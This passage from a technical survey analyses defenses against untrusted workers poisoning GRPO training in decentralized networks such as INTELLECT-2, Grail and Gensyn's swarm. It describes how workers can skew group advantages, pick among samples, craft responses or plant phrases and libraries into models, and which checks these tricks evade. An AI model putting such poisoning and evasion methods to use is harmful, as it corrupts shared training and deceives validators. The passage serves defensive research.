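A robust center, such as the median, limits the effect of a minority of unusual rewards. If a worker supplies most of the group, however, the honest responses become the unusual ones. In the earlier group of eight, the worker's responses score 0.9 and the honest ones score 0.4, except for one at 0.6. When the worker fills three slots, the group mean rises above 0.6, so that response gets a negative advantage. The median is only 0.5, which keeps the advantage positive, but it rises to 0.75 when the worker fills four slots. In a vertical network the worker supplies all eight responses, so no robust center can help.

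RoVR's blocks are meant to handle bad rewards that occur together as well as those scattered through the group. To tolerate $q$ completely bad blocks, it needs at least $2q+1$ blocks. To tolerate $s$ bad rewards inside each of the other blocks, every block needs at least $2s+1$ responses. The group must therefore contain at least $(2q+1)(2s+1)$ responses. Even with $q = s = 1$ this is nine, so a group of eight cannot have both guarantees. If the operator asks for both anyway, the published algorithm puts the whole group into one block.

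With nine responses in three blocks of three, the guarantee can hold with five corrupted rewards if three fill one block and each other block has one. Four corrupted rewards can break it if two blocks contain two each. RoVR draws the blocks at random, without regard to which rewards are corrupted, so four corrupted rewards fall into this arrangement 21% of the time, but a worker who could predict the blocks could produce it every time.

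RoVR has almost no effect when rewards are pass/fail. A poisoned response that passes gets a reward of 1, the same as an honest correct response, so its reward is not an outlier. When $c$ equals $\kappa$ and the group forms one block, RoVR gives the same advantages as GRPO, apart from the tiny $s_{\min}$. The center is then the value at which the bounded deviations sum to zero, and the divisor makes their mean square equal to one. Only GRPO's pair of values for correct and wrong responses meets both conditions. The test groups therefore keep their advantages of 2.65, 1.00 and 0.38.

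Using several blocks can make the result more extreme. With four blocks of two and one correct response, three of the blocks have a center of 0, and so does the group. The seven wrong responses then get advantages of about zero, and the correct one gets 2.83.

*MC-GRPO* (2026) uses a simpler robust center for small groups. It samples one extra response, subtracts the median reward, and leaves the median response out of the update. It scales by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the median reward. With pass/fail rewards, more than half of the responses in an odd-sized group share the median reward, so the median distance is zero and the small constant in the denominator sets the scale. An implementation would need a separate rule for this case.

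Nobody has trained a model on RoVR's altered scores. In ordinary training, Li and colleagues compared their full method with GSPO, a variant of GRPO that clips the probability ratio of whole responses instead of single tokens. They trained two models with two kinds of reward and tested each on five math benchmarks. Their method had the higher average in all 20 comparisons.

The full method also changes how the probability ratios are computed. The reward part was tested alone on only one model and reward type, where it gained an average of 1.0 point over GSPO across the five benchmarks, compared with 4.0 points for the full method. Two thirds of that 1.0 point came from AIME 2025, where the difference amounts to one more problem out of 30.

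### One scale for the whole batch

A trainer can also keep the group mean but divide by a standard deviation computed over the whole batch:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_{\text{group}})}{\mathrm{std}(r_{\text{batch}})}$$

*Part I* (2025), a study of training techniques for reasoning models, names REINFORCE++ as an earlier method that normalizes over the batch. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* shows that with group scaling, the squared advantages in every mixed group add up to the same total. With batch scaling, the total is proportional to the variance of the group's rewards, so a group with tiny reward differences gets small advantages.

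The three test groups form a batch of 24 responses, 12 of them correct, so the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.5. A correct response gets an advantage of 1.75, 1.00 or 0.25 in the three groups, and the total push is 0.22, 0.50 or 0.22. These values are all twice those under Dr. GRPO, so the relative weights of the groups are the same. A worker who fills a group with an even split therefore has the same relative gain over honest sampling as under Dr. GRPO.

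The standard deviation of the whole batch sets the absolute size of the advantages. If the model solves only 5% of the problems in a batch, the standard deviation is 0.22 and a lone correct response gets an advantage of 4.0, which is more than the 2.65 that GRPO allows. A worker who supplies a quarter of such a batch in evenly split groups would raise the standard deviation to 0.37 and shrink honest workers' advantages to 59% of their former size. The worker's own advantages shrink by the same factor, so this slows training more than it redirects it.

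Under batch scaling, one extreme reward reduces the contrast between the other responses less than under group scaling, but the response with that reward gets a larger advantage. If a reward that starts at the batch average rises by 16 batch standard deviations, in a batch of 384 rewards in groups of 16, the divisor grows by a factor of 1.29. The other responses keep 77% of their contrast, compared with the 3.6% that Li and colleagues measured under group scaling. The response with the extreme reward gets an advantage of about 11.6, whereas group scaling caps it at 3.87. Batch scaling therefore works best when the reward has a fixed range.

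Some evidence suggests that the choice depends on the kind of reward. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) argues that dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies errors when a reward model gives similar responses nearly equal scores. In its experiments, removing the division helped with such rewards and made little difference with pass/fail math rewards. That comparison did not include dividing by a batch-wide standard deviation instead.

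*Many Right Answers* made the direct comparison with a 2-billion-parameter model that recommends titles. It measured how many of the titles that people had actually suggested appeared in the model's list of 20:

| Reward for a title | Group scaling | Batch scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if anyone named it | 22.5% | 21.8% |
| Share of people who named it | 22.5% | 22.0% |

Group scaling did slightly better even with the graded reward, although it can magnify that reward's smallest differences up to 40-fold. With larger models, the two kinds of scaling did about equally well on the 0/1 reward.

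## Networks that restrict how a group is filled

A training network can also keep GRPO's formula and restrict what a worker may put into a group. Published documents describe four systems that differ widely in how strictly they limit this.

The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, on responses from machines that anyone could contribute. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a trusted cluster that trains the model, trusted validators that check submissions, and untrusted workers that generate the responses. In July 2025 the company used a similar network to generate four million responses for a public dataset, SYNTHETIC-2, without training a model on them.

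Grail ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays its participants. Workers called miners wrote the responses, validators checked them, and one central trainer updated the model. In Gensyn's swarm, each node trained its own model and shared its responses with the others, with no central trainer (Amico, Andrade and colleagues, 2025, *Sharing is Caring*).

| | INTELLECT-2 | Grail | Gensyn's swarm |
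|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the prompt | A formula that validators can replay | Public randomness | Each node, from its own questions |
| Who fills a group | One worker, 16 responses | One worker, 16 responses | One node, 8 responses |
| Fixed seed for sampling tokens | None described | None described | None described |
| Who computes the reward | The worker | The worker, and validators recompute it | Each node that trains on the group |
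| What others check | Prompt, model, token probabilities, ending, range of reported numbers | Prompt, model, token probabilities, ending, reward | Nothing described |

The "one worker" entry for INTELLECT-2 is an inference, based on the fact that its workers report advantages as well as rewards. A worker can calculate an advantage only from a complete group. SYNTHETIC-2 is not in the table because it formed no GRPO groups, but it did check how workers sampled their tokens.

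In November 2025 Blagoev and colleagues wrote that they knew of a few test deployments of decentralized reinforcement learning but no active system that paid its participants. That may already have been untrue, and it was out of date within months. Templar Research's *grail-v0*, which must date from October 2025 or later because it cites a paper from that month, describes a live network that paid miners by the number of valid responses they submitted. By February 2026, *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) had reported 7-billion-parameter models trained on Grail with responses from anonymous miners.

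In April 2026, Covenant AI, which ran Grail and two other Bittensor networks according to TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism*, announced that it was leaving Bittensor. Its founder accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of suspending payments to its networks, as The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* reported, and said Covenant would continue its work on decentralized training elsewhere. Steeves replied that he has no power to suspend payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). This section describes Grail as its developers documented it on Bittensor.

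### Assigning the prompts

INTELLECT-2 uses a random number generator to pick each worker's questions. The generator's seed, which determines its output, is the worker's address multiplied by the training step, plus the number of submissions the worker has made for that step. A validator can repeat the calculation and reject a worker that answered different questions. Jaghouar and colleagues introduced the rule to stop workers from picking easy questions or ones they had already completed.

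According to its README, one-covenant's *grail* chose problems using numbers from drand, a public randomness service, combined with the hash of a recent block on the chain. Validators checked that each miner had answered the prompts it was assigned.

Assigning prompts limits a worker's ability to pick questions that suit an attack. Gensyn's false-equation attack needs questions that involve 2 + 2. If one question in 100 does, a worker that chooses its own prompts can use such questions for all of its groups, while a worker with assigned prompts gets one about every hundred groups. A worker that chooses its prompts could also concentrate on those the model rarely solves, where a chosen group composition gains the most over an honest one.

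The assignment doesn't limit the composition of each group, so a worker that could choose all 16 rewards could give a correct response an advantage anywhere from 0.26 to 3.87.

### Checking the rewards

The launch post for Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2* training run states that workers compute the rewards and submit them with the advantages and the text. Validators then check that the rewards and advantages lie within preset bounds. GRPO's formula provides a natural upper bound for the advantages, which is $\sqrt{15} \approx 3.87$ in a group of 16. A trainer can also calculate the advantages from the rewards itself instead of relying on the reported ones, which takes almost no time.

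Grail's validators also recomputed the reward of each response they checked. In Gensyn's swarm, each node scores the groups it trains on, using its own reward function and the reference answer that came with each group.

INTELLECT-2 also turns a pass/fail reward into a graded one with a small length penalty. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, minus 0.0003 for every token by which the response misses a target length stated in the prompt. Prime Intellect added this penalty so that users could control how long the model thinks.

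A correct response that misses its target length by 4,000 tokens gets a reward of 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, which is lower than the 0 for a wrong response of exactly the right length. The correct response can therefore have a negative advantage, which is impossible with a plain pass/fail reward. Misses this large were possible in the main run because its targets went up to 10,000 tokens and the model didn't learn to follow them closely. The make-up of a group therefore includes the lengths of its responses as well as the number that pass. Validators can easily verify length by counting the tokens.

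### What a proof of the model leaves open

INTELLECT-2 uses a method called TOPLOC to prove that a worker ran the right model:

1. While writing a response, the worker records the model's final hidden states, the internal numbers from which the model calculates the probability of each next token. It stores a compact fingerprint of them for every 32 tokens, which slows generation by about 1%.
2. The worker submits the fingerprints with the response.
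3. A validator runs the finished text through its own copy of the model. It can process all the tokens at once, so checking is up to 100 times faster than writing.
4. The validator compares its hidden states with the fingerprints, allowing for the small differences that arise between graphics chips.
5. If a submission fails, the trainer never sees it, and the network penalizes the worker and removes it.

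Validators check only a random sample of the submissions. Workers don't know which ones, so cheating on any of them is risky.

Grail's proof uses the same idea, with a four-byte fingerprint for each token calculated from the 32 largest hidden-state values. In the version that Templar Research describes, the validator tested 16 positions in a response. A random guess would match at one position about 0.16% of the time and at all 16 with a probability of about $2^{-148}$.

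These proofs show that the hidden states came from the right model but, as Templar Research points out, not that the model chose the tokens. In Grail's early deployment, some miners wrote responses with a smaller model and then ran the right model over the finished text. Others altered the first few tokens of a response.

Grail therefore added a check on how likely each token is under the right model. Text from another source usually contains more tokens that are unlikely under that model, so validators looked at the 10th percentile and the median of the token probabilities. INTELLECT-2 has a similar check. It also requires a response to run to the maximum length or end with a stop token that has a probability above 0.1, because workers could otherwise save computation by stopping early.

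Honest responses sometimes fail the token check, so Grail banned a miner for failing it only if a significant fraction of the miner's sampled responses failed. Grail immediately banned any miner that failed the hidden-state proof. Both bans lasted about two hours. The checks don't formally rule out speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to accept or reject. Templar Research lists this among the open problems.

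Grail ran in windows of about six minutes, and its trainer used each window's responses while validators were still checking them. A bad submission from a trusted miner could therefore affect one window of training before anyone detected it. Templar Research reports that this didn't destabilize training in its experiments. Its 1.5-billion-parameter run made about three updates per window. According to Gensyn's paper, the phrase planted in models of the same size took about 40 iterations to reach nearly all responses, but the comparison is rough because the two setups differ.

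Checks of this kind cannot show that a response was the first one the worker drew. If a worker samples 32 responses and submits eight, those eight have the right hidden states and ordinary token probabilities, and the checks cannot detect the other 24. In Gensyn's length attack, the attacker drew 80 responses to each question and kept the longest ones with the highest reward, and the token-likelihood check missed it.

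### Fixing the seed for the tokens

A network can close this gap by also fixing the random numbers used to pick each token. Most software for running language models uses the Gumbel-Max method, which *DiFR* (2025) describes in full. The model gives every possible next token a score, then the sampler adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total.

Suppose the model gives token A a score of 2.0 and token B a score of 1.0, at the standard temperature of 1. If the random numbers are 0.1 for A and 1.5 for B, the totals are 2.1 and 2.5, and the sampler picks B. Over many seeds, the sampler picks A 73% of the time, as the scores imply. But a given seed always produces the same random numbers and therefore the same choice.

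If the network sets the seed for each slot in a group, every slot has only one valid response. A worker can still draw 32 samples for a group of eight, but 24 of them will not match any slot. The number of correct responses then depends on the model instead of the worker's selection. At a success rate of one in four, an honestly sampled group of eight has exactly four correct responses about 9% of the time, while a worker that can choose its eight from 32 samples could submit such a group almost every time.

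A fixed seed also rules out crafted responses, because an edited text no longer matches what the seed produces. Blagoev and colleagues proposed this defense but left building it to future work.

In a GRPO network, the seed has to come from a source that the worker doesn't control. Otherwise, a worker could try 100 seeds and submit the response it liked best. Grail's public randomness for problems shows one way to provide such a source. *EigenAI* (2026) describes an inference service whose output anyone can reproduce from the prompt, the seed and the sampling settings. Its users may change the seed and can still verify that an output matches the seed the operator declared. This protects a customer who wants to know that the operator ran the model as agreed, but it wouldn't stop a worker from picking among seeds.

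Exact reproduction also depends on the hardware. *EigenAI* reports identical results from 10,000 runs across two machines with the same type of chip. Scores from two different types of chip differed by about one part in ten million, so the service needs separate verifiers for each type. *DiFR* notes that such differences can change the chosen token even with the same seed.

In the example above, B wins by 0.4, so a tiny error in the scores would not matter. But a response with thousands of tokens will sometimes include a near tie, and one different token can change everything written after it. A validator can limit the problem by running the submitted text through its own model, checking the choice at each position separately, and allowing an occasional mismatch.

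Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) reports that the SYNTHETIC-2 network used this kind of sampling check, adding "reproducible Gumbel sampling proofs" to TOPLOC to detect tampering with how a worker samples. The false positive rate was 0.000925%, or 37 wrongful penalties in four million responses. At that rate, INTELLECT-2's batches of 4,096 responses would produce about one false alarm every 26 training steps if validators checked every response. The median check took 25 times less compute than repeating the original computation. The release gives no figure for how much actual tampering the checks caught, so it doesn't show how hard they are to defeat.

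SYNTHETIC-2's documentation also mentions "group-level" acceptance, but the group there is a chain of machines, not a GRPO group. Some of its models were too large for one machine, so several machines each ran one stage of the model and passed the results along. If the last stage passes the check, the network accepts the work of every machine in the chain. If it fails, validators replay the stages one at a time to find the first machine that went wrong.

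Fixed seeds don't suit every network. In Gensyn's swarm, each node trains its own model, so a node would need a copy of every other node's model to check their responses.

### Dividing a group among workers

Gensyn's swarm lets each node decide how much of its training data comes from other nodes. In the main experiments of Amico and colleagues, each of eight nodes trained on eight groups per round. Total reward was highest, at 1,093, when four of each node's groups came from other nodes. It was 946 with six outside groups, 854 with two, and 562 with none.

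The limit on outside groups also limits how much a hostile node can influence other nodes' training. If half of each node's groups come from outside and a quarter of the shared groups are hostile, about one eighth of each node's training data is hostile.

Part of the gain from sharing may come from filtering, because nodes that shared could discard unanimous groups before choosing which to train on, while nodes that trained alone had to use every group they produced. In a public demonstration with thousands of nodes and no such filter, sharing helped a 0.5-billion-parameter model but made little difference to a stronger 0.6-billion-parameter model.

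Sharing can also spread a habit quickly. Amico and colleagues removed a reward for correct formatting because the right format spread through the swarm almost immediately without it. Gensyn's planted phrase later spread in much the same way. The paper suggests developing filters for swarms whose members can't trust one another, but it doesn't test any.

A network can apply a similar limit inside each group by dividing the slots among randomly chosen workers. None of the four systems does this. Suppose four workers each fill two slots in a group of eight, and one worker is hostile. Its two responses make up a quarter of the group, as the three poisoned responses did in the earlier group of 12, so the advantages are the same. If both responses pass, their total push is 0.43 when all six honest responses fail, 0.14 when four of them pass, and zero when all six pass.

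The hostile worker can still get close to the maximum total push of 0.5 when every honest response fails, but it can no longer cause those failures. It also has less control over everyone else's advantages. If two honest responses pass, the hostile worker can add zero, one or two more passes, which gives each honest correct response an advantage of 1.73, 1.29 or 1.00. The largest of these is 1.7 times the smallest, compared with seven times when a worker controls the whole group. The exception is a group in which all six honest responses pass, because two more passes make it unanimous and set every advantage to zero.

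Random assignment makes it rare for hostile workers to fill a whole group. If a quarter of the workers in a large network are hostile and each group's eight slots are split evenly among four randomly chosen workers, hostile workers fill every slot in 0.4% of groups, compared with 25% in a vertical network. Under random assignment, they hold at most two slots in 74% of groups, so a robust center such as the median, which works only when most of the rewards are honest, becomes useful again.

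Mixing doesn't always reduce the total influence of hostile responses. Suppose workers are assigned at random, a quarter of them are hostile, and all the hostile responses pass. The average total push of those responses is 0.22 when the honest workers solve a quarter of the problems, which is above the limit of 0.125 for a vertical network. It falls to 0.09, below that limit, when they solve three quarters. Mixing therefore protects a network best when its model is already good at the task.

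In Gensyn's experiments, Blagoev and colleagues found that planting a phrase or a code library worked about as well in vertical networks as in horizontal ones. The length attack worked much better in a horizontal network, probably because the attacker's long responses share a group with shorter honest ones, which makes length stand out more in the comparison. Mixing workers' responses in a group limits how much one worker can influence the standard of comparison, but a network still has to check the text itself.

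Sharing a group among workers also brings new requirements. All the workers in a group should run the same model, because in Gensyn's later experiment with 1.5B and 3B models, sharing groups made the larger one worse. No worker should see the others' responses before submitting its own, because it could then choose its rewards to cancel or amplify theirs. The network can enforce this by having every worker first send a hash of its responses, a short code that commits the worker to a text without revealing it. The trainer also has to wait for the slowest of the four workers before calculating any advantages.

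Fixed seeds stop a worker from selecting or crafting responses, and with mixed groups, a worker that sends nothing leaves two slots empty instead of eight. Because the public seed determines the text, the trainer can ask another worker with the same model to generate the missing responses, so withholding them delays the network but doesn't change the composition of the group.
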